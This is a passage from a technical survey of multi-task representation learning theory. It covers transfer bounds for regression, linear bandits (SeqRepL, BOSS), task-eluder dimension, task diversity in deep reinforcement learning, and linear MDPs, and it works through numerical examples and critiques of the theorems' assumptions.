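The first task combines $\phi_1$ with $\psi_1$ and the second combines $\phi_1$ with $\psi_2$. The tasks use both output functions, so $\lambda_\psi=0.5$, but neither involves $\phi_2$, so $\lambda_\phi=0$ and they don't allow transfer to a new task that depends on $\phi_2$. However, a single source task with an invertible $M$ makes both eigenvalues positive as long as the covariances are not degenerate, because one system's dynamics already contain many prediction problems. Regression with single-number outputs needs at least $d$ tasks.

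Their Proposition 2 bounds the error of the best new head on the frozen functions by the average of the same error over the source tasks, multiplied by

$$C_{\text{new}}=\frac{\beta_x s_\phi}{\lambda_\phi}+\frac{\beta_y s_\psi}{\lambda_\psi}.$$

The numbers $s_\phi$ and $s_\psi$ measure how strongly the new task uses the two sets of functions. The number $\beta_x$ is the largest ratio of an input's probability in the new task to its probability in a source task, and $\beta_y$ is the same ratio for outcomes. The proof applies the regression argument twice. The part of $\phi$ that the learned functions miss is again a $d\times d$ matrix. The proof uses $\lambda_\phi$ to show that this matrix is small when the average error is small, and $\beta_x$ to bound how much it can grow from the source inputs to the new ones. The same steps for $\psi$ give the second term.

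Chemlal and colleagues add that transfer requires the source tasks to use all shared directions and to cover the new task's inputs. They give a one-sentence reason for each condition but no separate proof. The reasons are sound, because a learner cannot recover a direction that no source task uses, and the data do not constrain the learned functions at inputs that never occur. But this makes the conditions necessary only for transfer to every possible new task, and transfer to a particular new task may succeed without them. The constant $C_{\text{new}}$ is also stricter than necessary. It takes the worst ratio over all source tasks, so adding one source task with unrelated inputs makes it infinite, even though the remaining tasks may still determine the shared functions.

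The proposition concerns the error with unlimited target data, and the accompanying bound on the source error assumes independent pairs $(x,y)$, not trajectories. The experiments do use trajectories. In one, a particle moves between three wells of an energy landscape whose shape varies from system to system. Chemlal and colleagues learned the shared functions on 750 systems and froze them for 150 new ones. With 80,000 observations of each new system, the average error in the operator was 0.075, against 0.115 for the same kind of network trained on each system alone. With 5,000 observations, the errors were 0.261 and 0.297. The relative gain grew with the amount of target data, the opposite of what one would expect from a method for tasks with little data. The method was also weak with very few samples in a separate experiment on synthetic distributions, which they attributed to inverting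 covariance matrices estimated from so little data.

The quantities $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ are awkward for reinforcement learning because they compare probabilities of raw observations. A bound on them is therefore a condition similar to observational reachability, and feature coverage alone does not guarantee it.

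## Linear bandits that arrive one after another: doing without task diversity

The regression theorems take their inputs as given, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses its own. The simplest problem with this feature is the linear bandit, which is reinforcement learning with one-step episodes. In each round the learner picks an action $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, from a fixed set, and receives the reward

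$$y=\langle x,\theta\rangle+\text{noise}.$$

It doesn't know $\theta$. In a music service, for example, $x$ might describe a song and $\theta$ a listener's taste.

In the sequential setting, $K$ such tasks arrive one after another, and each lasts $\tau$ rounds. Every task has its own parameter $\theta_k$, but all of them lie in the same $d$-dimensional subspace:

$$\theta_k=Bw_k,$$

where $B$ is a $D\times d$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The shared representation is $\phi(x)=B^\top x$, and $w_k$ is the head. The learner cannot return to a task once it is over. There is no separate target task, because each task benefits from the ones before it and provides data for the ones after it. The theorems bound the total regret over all $K$ tasks.

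A learner that ignores the shared subspace can explore and then commit. Suppose the actions form a ball of radius 1. The learner spends $\tau_1$ rounds playing the $D$ axis directions equally often, which gives an estimate of $\theta$ with a squared error of about $D^2/\tau_1$. For the rest of the task it plays the action that points along its estimate. Because the ball is round, a slightly wrong direction costs only the square of the error per round, so the regret is about

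$$\tau_1+\tau\,\frac{D^2}{\tau_1},$$

and the best choice, $\tau_1=D\sqrt\tau$, makes this of order $D\sqrt\tau$. A learner that knows $B$ only has to explore $d$ directions, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt\tau$. With $D=100$ and $d=5$ that is 20 times less.

To find $B$, the learner has to explore all $D$ directions in at least some tasks, and the early tasks may not reveal the whole subspace. Suppose $d=2$, the first 2,500 heads are all $(1,0)$, and the next is $(0,1)$. However carefully the learner explored the early tasks, it knows one direction well, and its estimate of the other is only noise. If it explores task 2,501 inside its estimated subspace, its actions are all nearly orthogonal to the new $\theta$, so the rewards are close to zero and contain almost no information about its direction. The regret on that task grows in proportion to $\tau$, and the learner is no better prepared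 for the next one.

### Assuming the problem away

*Non-Stationary Representation Learning in Sequential Linear Bandits* (Qin, Menara and colleagues, 2022) excludes such sequences by assuming that every stretch of $\ell$ consecutive tasks is diverse, for some fixed length $\ell$. Specifically, there must be a constant $\nu>0$ such that the average of $w_kw_k^\top$ over any such stretch has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\nu/d$. If the heads have length 1 and use all directions equally, $\nu$ is 1.

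The algorithm, SeqRepL, works in cycles. In cycle $n$ it explores $L$ tasks fully, with $L$ of the same order as $\ell$. It averages $\hat\theta\hat\theta^\top$ over all the tasks it has explored fully and takes the top $d$ singular vectors as its estimate of $B$. For the next $nL$ tasks it explores only within the estimated subspace. Full exploration becomes rarer as the estimate improves, and the schedule doesn't depend on $K$. With a million tasks and $L=25$ there are about 283 cycles, so SeqRepL explores about 7,000 tasks fully, or 0.7%.

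If $\ell$ is about $d^2$ and $\nu$ is about 1, the total regret is of order

$$Kd\sqrt\tau+Dd\sqrt{K\tau},$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the regret of a learner that knows $B$, and the second grows only with $\sqrt K$. But the full bound also contains $Dd\sqrt{K\tau}/\nu^2$, which becomes useless when one direction is rare. In one of their simulations $\nu$ is about 0.01 and $d=3$, and the bound promises an improvement over separate learning only for far more than $9\times10^8$ tasks. SeqRepL was clearly better after 400. The theorem is therefore very pessimistic about weak directions, at least when the heads are otherwise well behaved.

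Qin and colleagues also let the shared subspace change occasionally. To detect a change, the learner uses some rounds of each task to try actions perpendicular to its estimated subspace, where the reward should be pure noise. This check could also reveal a direction that earlier tasks never used. If the check detects a signal, however, the algorithm discards its estimate and relearns the subspace from the tasks that follow, which must again be diverse.

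### How BOSS learns the subspace

*Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gave the first useful guarantee for the sequential setting that doesn't assume task diversity. Its algorithm, BOSS (Bandit Online Subspace Selection), keeps a long list of candidate subspaces and learns which to use, instead of computing the subspace from past data.

1. Before the first task, the learner draws up a finite list of $d$-dimensional subspaces, fine enough that every possible subspace is close to one on the list. All candidates start with the same weight.
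2. At the start of each task it draws a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It also tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $p$.
3. On heads, it ignores the candidate and explores all $D$ directions for $\tau_1$ rounds, then commits to its estimate $\hat\theta$. Next it checks every candidate on the list. If $\hat\theta$ lies within a tolerance $\alpha$ of a candidate, that candidate scores a hit, and otherwise it scores a miss. The learner multiplies the weight of each candidate that missed by roughly one half.
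4. On tails, it explores only the $d$ directions of the drawn candidate for $\tau_2$ rounds, fits the $d$ weights of the head, and commits. The candidates' weights stay as they are, because restricted exploration does not reveal how much of $\theta$ lies outside the candidate.

Hits and misses represent costs. If the drawn candidate nearly contains $\theta$, restricted exploration has a regret of order

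$$\tau_2+\tau\Big(\frac{d^2}{\tau_2}+\alpha^2\Big),$$

and if it doesn't, the regret can be as large as $\tau$. Take $D=100$, $d=5$ and $\tau=K=10^6$, and ignore constants and logarithms. The settings in the theorem are then $p\approx0.046$, $\tau_1\approx464{,}000$ and $\tau_2=5{,}000$. A hit costs about 32,000, a miss costs 1,000,000, and a fully explored task costs about 486,000. Separate learning costs about 200,000 per task on the same accounting. BOSS therefore loses heavily on the 5% of tasks that it explores fully, and gains on nearly all the others.

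The weights keep misses rare. Suppose that on some explored task the candidates that miss hold a fraction $q$ of the total weight, which is also the probability of drawing one of them. Halving their weights reduces the total by a fraction $q/2$. If each candidate starts with weight 1, the total starts at the length of the list. With high probability, some candidate is so close to the true subspace that it never misses, so the total never falls below 1. The values of $q$ over all explored tasks therefore add up to at most twice the logarithm of the list's length, and this logarithm is of order $dD$. The coin makes the explored tasks a fair sample of all tasks, even if an adversary chooses the tasks, so the expected number of misses over the whole sequence is of order $dD/p$. In the example this is about 11,000 tasks in a million.

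If a new direction appears late in the sequence, the candidates that lack it start to fit poorly, and their weights fall. This happens however many earlier tasks they fitted, because the good candidate fitted those too.

### What the guarantee costs

Full exploration adds $Kp\tau_1$ to the regret, the tolerance $\alpha$ adds $K\tau D^2/\tau_1$, and the misses add $\tau dD/p$. All three depend on how much the learner explores, and balancing them gives a term of order $K^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}Dd^{1/3}$. The complete bound has three more terms. One of them, $KD^2$, covers the case where the ideal exploration phase would be longer than the task.

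| Method | Total regret, up to constants and logarithms | $D=100$, $d=5$, $\tau=K=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | $KD\sqrt\tau$ | $10^{11}$ |
| BOSS | $Kd\sqrt\tau+K^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}Dd^{1/3}+KD^2+\tau dD$ | $3.3\times10^{10}$ |
| SeqRepL, diverse tasks | $Kd\sqrt\tau+Dd\sqrt{K\tau}$ | $5.5\times10^9$ |
| Known subspace | $Kd\sqrt\tau$ | $5\times10^9$ |

In this example BOSS has a third of the regret of separate learning but six times that of SeqRepL, whose regret figure assumes $\nu$ is about 1. SeqRepL can average its estimates over thousands of explored tasks, so its subspace becomes much more accurate than any single $\hat\theta$. BOSS evaluates each candidate using one noisy $\hat\theta$ at a time, so each exploration phase must be very long.

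BOSS improves on the separate-learning bound of $KD\sqrt\tau$ only when $K$ is much larger than $d\sqrt\tau$ and $\tau$ is much larger than $D^2$. The terms $K^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}Dd^{1/3}$ and $\tau dD$ in the BOSS bound are smaller than $KD\sqrt\tau$ exactly when $K>d\sqrt\tau$, and the term $KD^2$ is smaller exactly when $\tau>D^2$. With a million rounds per task, $d\sqrt\tau$ is 5,000 tasks, and with that many tasks the bound for BOSS is about $1.1\times10^9$, twice the $5\times10^8$ for separate learning. Even with unlimited tasks, the bound for BOSS at $\tau=10^6$ stays at least three times the bound $Kd\sqrt\tau$ for a known subspace, because $KD^2$ is twice $Kd\sqrt\tau$. The two bounds become close only when $\tau$ is well above $D^4/d^2$, or four million rounds.

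Nobody knows how much of this regret is unavoidable. The best known lower bound is of order $Kd\sqrt\tau+D\sqrt{dK\tau}$, about $5.2\times10^9$ in the example, and it holds even for diverse tasks. Duong and colleagues suspect that their regret is larger because they assume nothing about diversity, but they do not prove it.

BOSS also keeps several other assumptions. The action set must be the same ellipsoid in every task. An ellipsoid lets the learner explore in every direction and makes the loss from a small error quadratic in that error. If the set has corners, a small error can make the learner choose the wrong corner, and the loss is then proportional to the error. The length of $\theta_k$ must lie between two positive constants, because the best action depends on the direction of $\theta_k$, which is hard to estimate when $\theta_k$ is very short. BOSS assumes that the learner knows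 $K$, $d$ and $\tau$, although an upper bound on $d$ is enough. The learner can do without $K$ by guessing the number of tasks and doubling the guess whenever the actual number exceeds it.

The algorithm is also impractical as written, because its list of candidates grows exponentially with $dD$. In the small problem that Duong and colleagues simulated, with $D=10$ and $d=3$, the theory requires about $10^{31}$ candidates, so they used 100,000 random ones instead. With $D=100$ and $d=5$, the required number has over a thousand digits. The simulation had 4,000 tasks of 500 rounds, and new directions appeared at tasks 1, 2,501 and 3,501, so the tasks were not diverse. BOSS had lower regret than both separate learning and SeqRepL. One version of BOSS had the true subspace added to its list, which a real learner could not do, but the version without it also had lower regret than both, even though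 its estimate of the subspace was worse than SeqRepL's. The experiment supports the idea of reweighting candidates, though only in ten dimensions, with five runs per method and tuned settings.

### When all tasks run at once

In the parallel setting the learner plays all $K$ tasks side by side, choosing one action in each task in every round. Here diversity is much easier to drop. Cella, Pacreau and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-task Representation Learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits*, do it with a penalty. After each round they estimate the $D\times K$ matrix $\Theta$ whose columns are the task parameters by minimising

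$$\text{average squared error}+\lambda\,(\text{sum of the singular values of }\Theta).$$

The trace norm is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it pushes small singular values to zero, so the estimate tends to have low rank and the learner doesn't have to know $d$. In every task the learner plays the action that looks best under the current estimate.

The actions come from a finite set that changes in every round, which makes all the rates lower than with an ellipsoid. Cella and colleagues prove a total regret of order

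$$K\sqrt{d\tau}+\sqrt{dDK\tau},$$

compared with $K\sqrt{D\tau}$ for separate learning. Once there are more tasks than raw dimensions, this matches a learner that knows the subspace. The bound holds from about $d^2$ rounds per task, whereas they report that an earlier method by Yang and colleagues needs $D^2$ rounds and must be told $d$.

The proof does not need diversity because there are no future tasks. The regression proof first showed that the learner's total error on the source tasks was small, and needed diversity only to extend this result to a new head. For a parallel learner, the first step is enough. An error in a direction that only one task uses harms only that task and adds little to the total, and an error in a direction that no task uses does no harm. Cella and colleagues leave the sequential case, with its unseen tasks, to future work.

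They do need assumptions about the actions. The action sets must be random draws from a fixed distribution that is roughly symmetric, so that a vector and its mirror image have comparable probabilities. A learner that always plays the action that looks best then still sees varied data, because the available actions change from round to round. If the same ten actions came up in every round, the learner could settle on a bad one and never find out. The experiments provide little evidence about undiverse tasks, since the heads were random Gaussian vectors, but they do show a clear benefit from sharing. With 50 raw dimensions and 40 rounds per task, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 cut the reward of separate learning by 48%, and that of the trace-norm method by about 25%.

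Some later work on parallel tasks still relies on a form of task diversity. *RepUCB* (2026) assumes that the matrix of task parameters is incoherent, meaning that its low-rank structure is spread over many tasks, which rules out directions that only a few tasks use. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) studies learners that must keep their reward from falling too far below a baseline. Its regret bound depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the task-parameter matrix, so it worsens when some directions are weak.

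### Counting how often a sequence can surprise the learner

BOSS explores fully at random times because it doesn't know whether its current features suit a new task. A learner that could test this with little data would need to do extra work only when the test failed. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) develops this idea for supervised learning, where an adversary may again choose the order of the tasks. The learner may request as many labelled examples of the current task as it likes, and must reach an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task.

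The algorithm keeps one feature map $\hat\phi$. When a new task arrives, it freezes $\hat\phi$, fits a head to a small sample, and compares the resulting error with the lowest error any predictor could achieve. If the two are close, it keeps $\hat\phi$. If not, it requests a large sample, stores it, and refits $\hat\phi$ jointly on the stored samples from the first task and every task that has failed this test.

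How often can the test fail? Wang and colleagues call the answer the task-eluder dimension. It adapts the eluder dimension, which Xu and Tewari also used in their lower bound for transfer, from single inputs to whole tasks. Take the true features $\phi$ and a sequence of heads. The next task counts as new if there is some other feature map $\phi'$ such that

- $\phi'$ fits all the earlier tasks, with a total excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ once their heads have been refitted, and
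- no head on top of $\phi'$ brings the excess error on the next task down to $\varepsilon/2$.

A learner that has seen only the earlier tasks might well be using $\phi'$, which would fit the next task poorly. The task-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every task is new in this sense. For linear features with linear heads, it is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, regardless of the number or order of the tasks. In the earlier bandit example, with 2,500 heads equal to $(1,0)$ and then one equal to $(0,1)$, the test would fail at task 2,501, and the learner would need one more large sample.

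The word "total" in the first condition is essential. Requiring only that $\phi'$ fit each earlier task to within $\varepsilon$ would give a better bound if it worked, but Wang and colleagues construct an infinite sequence of linear classification tasks that are all new under that requirement. A representation can have small error on each of many tasks and still use the wrong subspace, so the learner has to fit its stored tasks more accurately as their number grows.

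For linear features the total number of samples is of order

$$\frac{dK+Dd^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. The first term pays for the tests, and a learner that knew $\phi$ would need about as many samples to fit the heads. The cost of learning the features does not grow with $K$. With $D=100$ and $d=5$ it is $12{,}500/\varepsilon^2$, while the tests for a million tasks take $5{,}000{,}000/\varepsilon^2$.

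The guarantee requires the learner to know the noise level of every task, that is, the error of the best possible predictor. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a bad fit comes from noisy labels or from missing features. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and consider two kinds of task. In one, the labels are pure noise with variance 1. In the other, the labels have the same variance but are almost entirely determined by the input's component along a random direction outside the learned subspace. The frozen features predict nothing in either case, but in the second a better feature map would remove 99% of the error. Wang and colleagues prove that no test can reliably tell the two apart with fewer than about $\sqrt D$ samples, so without the noise level a test whose sample size depends only on $d$ is impossible. A learner that knows only an upper limit on the noise can still run the algorithm, but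 the algorithm then guarantees an error of at most that limit plus $\varepsilon$.

In experiments with 50 tasks each, the algorithm updated its features only a few times. On synthetic data with 3, 5 and 8 features, it made about 3, 5 and 8 updates respectively, except that with 8 features and very noisy labels it made only about 5. With a convolutional network of 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it made 8 updates on average and kept the error on every task below the target of 15%. Each CIFAR-10 task was to distinguish one class from five others. This is a fairly easy test, because with only ten classes the tasks soon resemble one another.

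All of this concerns supervised learning, where the inputs have the same distribution in every task and vary in all directions whatever features the learner uses. Even a small random sample is therefore affected by directions that the features lack. A bandit learner that explores only inside its subspace learns nothing about the directions outside it, which is why BOSS must choose at random when to explore all directions.

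### More diverse tasks in deep reinforcement learning

These results treat task diversity as helpful but not always available. In deep reinforcement learning, where the whole network keeps changing, diversity can also be harmful. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, measured this in Banyan, a grid world they built for the purpose. The agent sees a 6-by-6 grid and a goal object, and has to make that object by combining and transforming others in the right order, without being shown the recipe.

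The agent trained on ten sets of tasks in turn, for $10^8$ steps each, and no layout or full-length recipe structure appeared in more than one set. Each set combined $n$ layouts with $n$ of the longest recipes, giving $n^2$ combinations, with $n$ between 1 and 256. The weights carried over from one set to the next. Seth and colleagues measured the transfer gap, the success rate at the start of a new set minus the success rate at the end of the previous one.

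As $n$ grew, the gap at every switch shrank towards zero, so with many layouts and recipes the agent began each new set about as well as it had finished the last. But it then improved little. With $n=16$, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, it was 0.79 on the third set and only 0.81 on the tenth. For $n=32$, 64 and 128, the success rate at the end of the tenth set was 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83.

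Meanwhile, the agent with $n=256$ kept getting better at old tasks. Its success rate on the first set rose from 0.77 when it finished training there to 0.93 after the tenth set, without further training on the first set in between. Seth and colleagues conclude that later training refined what the sets have in common but captured less of what is specific to each new one. They suggest that the agent's early experience may have biased it, but do not test this.

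None of the remedies they tried restored steady improvement at high diversity. These included larger networks, a transformer in place of the recurrent memory, continual replacement of little-used units, extra training on earlier sets, and a separate output layer for each set. With separate output layers, success fell to about 0.1 at every switch before it recovered. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles whose structure is much less regular.

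Part of the effect may come from the fixed training budget. With $n=256$ a set has 65,536 combinations, so $10^8$ steps allow only about 1,500 steps for each, compared with about 390,000 for $n=16$. An agent with few combinations has time to memorise them, which would raise its success rate at the end of each set. But the budget does not explain everything, since the agent with $n=256$ did better than the agent with $n=16$ on the first set and fell behind only later.

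The experiments do not contradict the theorems, because the theorems assume frozen features and a newly fitted linear head, whereas Seth and colleagues updated every weight throughout. They also measured diversity by the number of tasks, which can grow without adding a new direction to the heads. The main runs used three random seeds.

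## Linear Markov decision processes with simulators for every task

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, a learner must find a way to reach a rare state before it can collect data there. *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP* (Lu, Huang and Du, 2021) proves one of the first transfer theorems for Markov decision processes with unknown features. It avoids this difficulty by giving the learner generative access to every task, including the target. The learner therefore never has to explore, and the theorem bounds the number of simulator calls it needs to find a good policy.

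### Regression from the last step to the first

Like LSVI-UCB, the algorithm works backwards through the episode. At step $h$ it does the following.

1. In each source task, it draws state-action pairs from a chosen distribution.
2. It calls the simulator $(H-h+1)^2$ times at each pair and averages the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
3. It fits one feature map $\hat\phi_h$ and $K$ weight vectors to all these averages together, by least squares.
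4. It sets the value of each state to the largest fitted $Q$ over the actions, and moves to step $h-1$.

The value of the next state can be as large as $H-h$, so an estimate from a single call can be off by that much. Averaging repeated calls reduces the noise to about 1 at every step. On the target task, the learner runs the same loop with $\hat\phi_h$ frozen.

Lu and colleagues bound the error at every state and action because a small average error is not enough. The estimate at step $h$ uses the estimated values at step $h+1$, and the final policy may visit states that were rare in the data. If the error is at most $\epsilon_h$ everywhere at step $h$, the final policy's value falls short of the optimal value by at most $2\sum_h\epsilon_h$.

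### The constant $\kappa$

The step from an average error to a worst-case error introduces the constant that Lu and colleagues call least-activated-feature abundance:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E_{q}[\hat\phi(s,a)\hat\phi(s,a)^\top]\big)},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the target samples. (It is unrelated to the $\kappa$ in the regression bound of Du and colleagues.) Suppose the fitted function differs from the best one by $\hat\phi(s,a)^\top u$ for some vector $u$. Its average squared error is then at least $\|u\|^2/\kappa$. If the features have length at most 1, the squared error at any single state and action is at most $\|u\|^2$, which is at most $\kappa$ times the average.

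With one-hot features, $\kappa$ is one over the probability of the rarest feature. It is at least $d$, and much larger if the samples rarely include some feature. It resembles $1/\psi$ from the feature coverage condition, but it depends on the learned features, which the learner can inspect. With a simulator, the learner can compute $\kappa$ for any sampling plan and improve the plan before collecting any target data.

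Lu and colleagues bound the lost reward by a quantity of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\Phi)^2\kappa d}{nK}+\frac{\kappa d}{m}},$$

where $n$ and $m$ count the simulator calls per step of the episode in each source task and in the target task. $C(\Phi)$ measures the size of the class of feature maps, and its square is comparable to a number of parameters. One factor of $H$ comes from adding up the errors over the episode and the other from the repeated calls. To lose at most $\varepsilon$, the target learner needs $m$ of order $\kappa dH^4/\varepsilon^2$. Without pre-training the bound is $C(\Phi)^2$ times larger.

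With $d=H=10$, $\kappa=10$, $C(\Phi)^2=1000$ and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, the target learner needs $10^6$ simulator calls per step, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $10^9$ from scratch. With 100 source tasks, each source task needs about $10^7$. If the target samples neglect one feature and $\kappa$ rises to 100, the target learner needs $10^7$ calls per step even if the learned features are perfect.

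Lu and colleagues tested this in a 5-by-5 grid with 19 free positions, where each observation contained the position and 81 noise values. They gave the learner the true features and changed only the sampling. The learner reached a stable, good policy after about 300 samples with $\kappa\approx20$ and after about 1,000 with $\kappa\approx100$. The number of samples therefore grew by a factor of a little over three, compared with the factor of five that the theorem predicts.

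They also learned the features on 80 source tasks in the same grid. With $10^5$ samples per source task, the target learner needed about 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. Pre-training therefore used 8 million samples and saved about 9,000 on each target task, so it would take roughly 900 target tasks to save as many samples as pre-training used.

### What the source tasks must look like

Lu and colleagues define diversity by the weights $w_{k,h}=\theta_{k,h}+\sum_{s'}\mu_{k,h}(s')V^\star_{k,h+1}(s')$ of the optimal $Q$ function in source task $k$ at step $h$. They assume that each $w_{k,h}$ has norm of order $H-h+1$ and that the matrix $W_h$ of these vectors satisfies $\sigma_{\min}(W_h)^2\gtrsim K(H-h+1)^2/d$. This is the condition of Du and colleagues, applied separately at each step.

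The condition depends on the rewards as well as the transitions, so source tasks with identical transitions can satisfy it if their rewards differ enough. At the last step there is no next state, so $w_{k,H}=\theta_{k,H}$ and the reward vectors alone must span all $d$ dimensions. The length requirement also excludes some ordinary tasks. With one-hot features, the weights are the $Q$ values. If the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a goal, the weight vector has length at most $\sqrt d$, which is too short when many more than $\sqrt d$ steps remain.

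Another difficulty, absent in regression, is that the learner fits estimated values, so its regression targets have slightly different weights from the optimal $w_{k,h}$. Lu and colleagues' proof that these estimated weights are also diverse requires the value estimates in each source task to be accurate already. For linear features $\phi(x)=B^\top x$, where $x$ is a list of $D$ raw numbers, this takes more than about $D^2d^2$ samples in every source task, however many source tasks there are. Solving each source task separately would take no more samples than that, so the theorem shows a benefit for the target task but not for the source tasks.

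The benefit for linear features is also smaller than they report. They say that learning from scratch takes $D^2d^2$ samples and learning with transfer takes $d^2$, a difference of a factor of $D^2$. They get the from-scratch figure by setting $K=1$ in their bound, but the theorem requires at least $2d$ source tasks. A learner can ignore the features and fit $D$ weights to the raw inputs. If it samples the $D$ axis directions equally often, its average squared error after $m$ samples is of order $D/m$ and its worst-case error is at most $D$ times that, so about $D^2$ samples are enough. With $D=100$ and $d=10$, transfer then reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100, not 10,000.

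### Why the coverage condition is strong

For non-linear features, Lu and colleagues assume, in addition to a small $\kappa$, that the learner knows or can compute a distribution $q$ over states and actions with three properties.

The first property concerns every pair of candidate feature maps $\phi$ and $\phi'$ in $\Phi$. Their outputs together form a vector of $2d$ numbers, and averaging its outer product with itself under $q$ gives a matrix. The estimate of this matrix from the source samples must be within 10% of the truth in every direction, for all pairs at once. Pairs matter because the learner's error is the difference between a function linear in $\hat\phi$ and one linear in the true $\phi$, and nobody knows beforehand which candidate it will choose. Agarwal, Song and colleagues read the assumption as requiring a full-rank covariance between any two candidates, whereas their own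 theorem requires coverage only of the true features.

This requires many samples when the class is large. Suppose one candidate has a feature that equals 1 on a single image and 0 on all others, and that image has probability one in a million under $q$. Until the image appears in the data, the estimated variance of that feature is zero, so it is not within 10% of the true variance. The learner needs millions of samples, even if the true features have nothing to do with that image.

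The distribution $q$ must also ensure that an error that is small on average under $q$ is small at every state and action. For linear features this is easy, since sampling the $D$ axis directions uniformly keeps the worst squared error within $D$ times the average. A non-linear candidate can be wrong on only one image out of a million, which makes its worst error a million times the average. Lu and colleagues give no method for finding a suitable $q$ outside the linear case.

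Finally, they assume that the features are unique up to a linear map. If two candidates, each with some weight vector, make nearly the same predictions under $q$, an invertible matrix must turn one candidate into the other at all inputs. As written, this is too strong. Let $\phi(x)=(x_1,x_2)$ and $\phi'(x)=(x_1,x_3)$, and give both the weights $(1,0)$. The predictions agree exactly, but no matrix turns $x_2$ into $x_3$. Lu and colleagues state that linear features satisfy the assumption automatically, but the features in this example are linear and violate it. It would be more reasonable to require agreement on a diverse set of heads. Their proof for linear features does not use the assumption, but their theorem for non-linear features depends on it.

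### Low inherent Bellman error instead of simulators

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*, do not assume simulators, coverage or diversity. Their learner plays $K$ tasks in parallel with online access, for $T$ episodes each. It is given a $D$-dimensional feature vector $x(s,a)$ for each state-action pair and looks for a $d$-dimensional subspace that contains the weights of all $K$ value functions.

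They also weaken the linear Markov decision process. Let $\mathcal Q_h$ be the set of all lists of $K$ linear functions whose weight vectors share a $d$-dimensional subspace. For a function $Q$ at step $h+1$, the Bellman backup in task $k$ is

$$(\mathcal T^k_hQ)(s,a)=r^k_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance between such a backup and the nearest functions in the class:

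$$\mathcal I_h=\sup_{(Q^1,\dots,Q^K)\in\mathcal Q_{h+1}}\ \inf_{(\tilde Q^1,\dots,\tilde Q^K)\in\mathcal Q_h}\ \sup_{s,a,k}\big|\tilde Q^k(s,a)-(\mathcal T^k_hQ^k)(s,a)\big| .$$

Let $\mathcal I$ be the largest $\mathcal I_h$ over all steps $h$. If all tasks are linear Markov decision processes with the same features $\phi(s,a)=B^\top x(s,a)$, then $\mathcal I=0$.

The weaker assumption makes exploration harder. In a linear Markov decision process the backup of every function is linear, including one with an exploration bonus. A low inherent Bellman error guarantees this only for linear functions, and LSVI-UCB's bonus contains a square root. Adding that bonus at each step could make the errors grow exponentially over the episode. Hu and colleagues instead choose the weights for all tasks and steps together before each episode, picking those that predict the highest total value while staying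 close to the regression estimates. They knew of no efficient way to solve this optimisation problem.

With $Q$ values scaled to at most 1, the total regret is of order

$$HK\sqrt{dDT}+HD\sqrt{dKT}+HKT\sqrt D\,\mathcal I ,$$

where separate learning has $HKD\sqrt T$ in place of the first two terms. With $D=100$, $d=5$ and $K=100$, those two terms add up to 45% of the figure for separate learning, and with very many tasks they approach 22%. The last term never fades. For $H=10$ and $\mathcal I=0.001$ it allows a loss of 0.1 per episode, a tenth of the largest possible value.

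As in the parallel bandits of Cella and colleagues, the learner needs no diversity because the regret covers only the tasks it trains on. The theorem gives no guarantee for a new task, and it requires linear features.

### Non-linear features and dependence on past data

*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) extends this parallel setting to non-linear features. It keeps the assumption of low inherent Bellman error and replaces $D$ with the eluder dimension $d_E$ of the class of value functions. For linear functions of $D$ raw numbers, $d_E$ is about $D$, and in the bandit case the bound matches that of Hu and colleagues.

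They also prove a transfer theorem for a learner that plays $K$ source tasks for $n$ rounds each, freezes $\hat\phi$, and runs a standard linear bandit algorithm on a new task for $T$ rounds. One of the theorem's two conditions is the linear span condition, with a bound on the sum of the span coefficients' absolute values. This is weaker than the 2021 theorem's requirement of a full-rank matrix.

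The other is a form of data coverage based on dependence. An input $x$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a sequence of earlier inputs if any two candidate functions whose squared differences on the sequence sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$ also differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at $x$. Every input in the target task must be $\varepsilon$-dependent on at least $\gamma n/d_E$ separate sequences in the source data, for some constant $\gamma>0$.

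The number of sequences matters because each one is a separate check on the learned function. If the learned and true functions differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x$, their squared differences must add up to more than $\varepsilon^2$ on every one of these sequences. The fit to the source data keeps the overall sum below about $Kd+\log N$, where $N$ is the number of feature maps needed to approximate every member of $\Phi$. With many sequences, $\varepsilon$ must therefore be small. The resulting regret on the target is of order

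$$T\sqrt{\frac{K\,d_E\,(Kd+\log N)}{\gamma n}}+d\sqrt T .$$

The first term comes from imperfect features, and the second from learning the head. With $d=10$, $d_E=100$, $K=20$, $\log N=1000$, $\gamma=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the first term falls to the size of the second only when each source task lasts about 240 million rounds. With 40 source tasks, each must last 560 million rounds. Taken literally, the bound gets worse as the learner adds source tasks.

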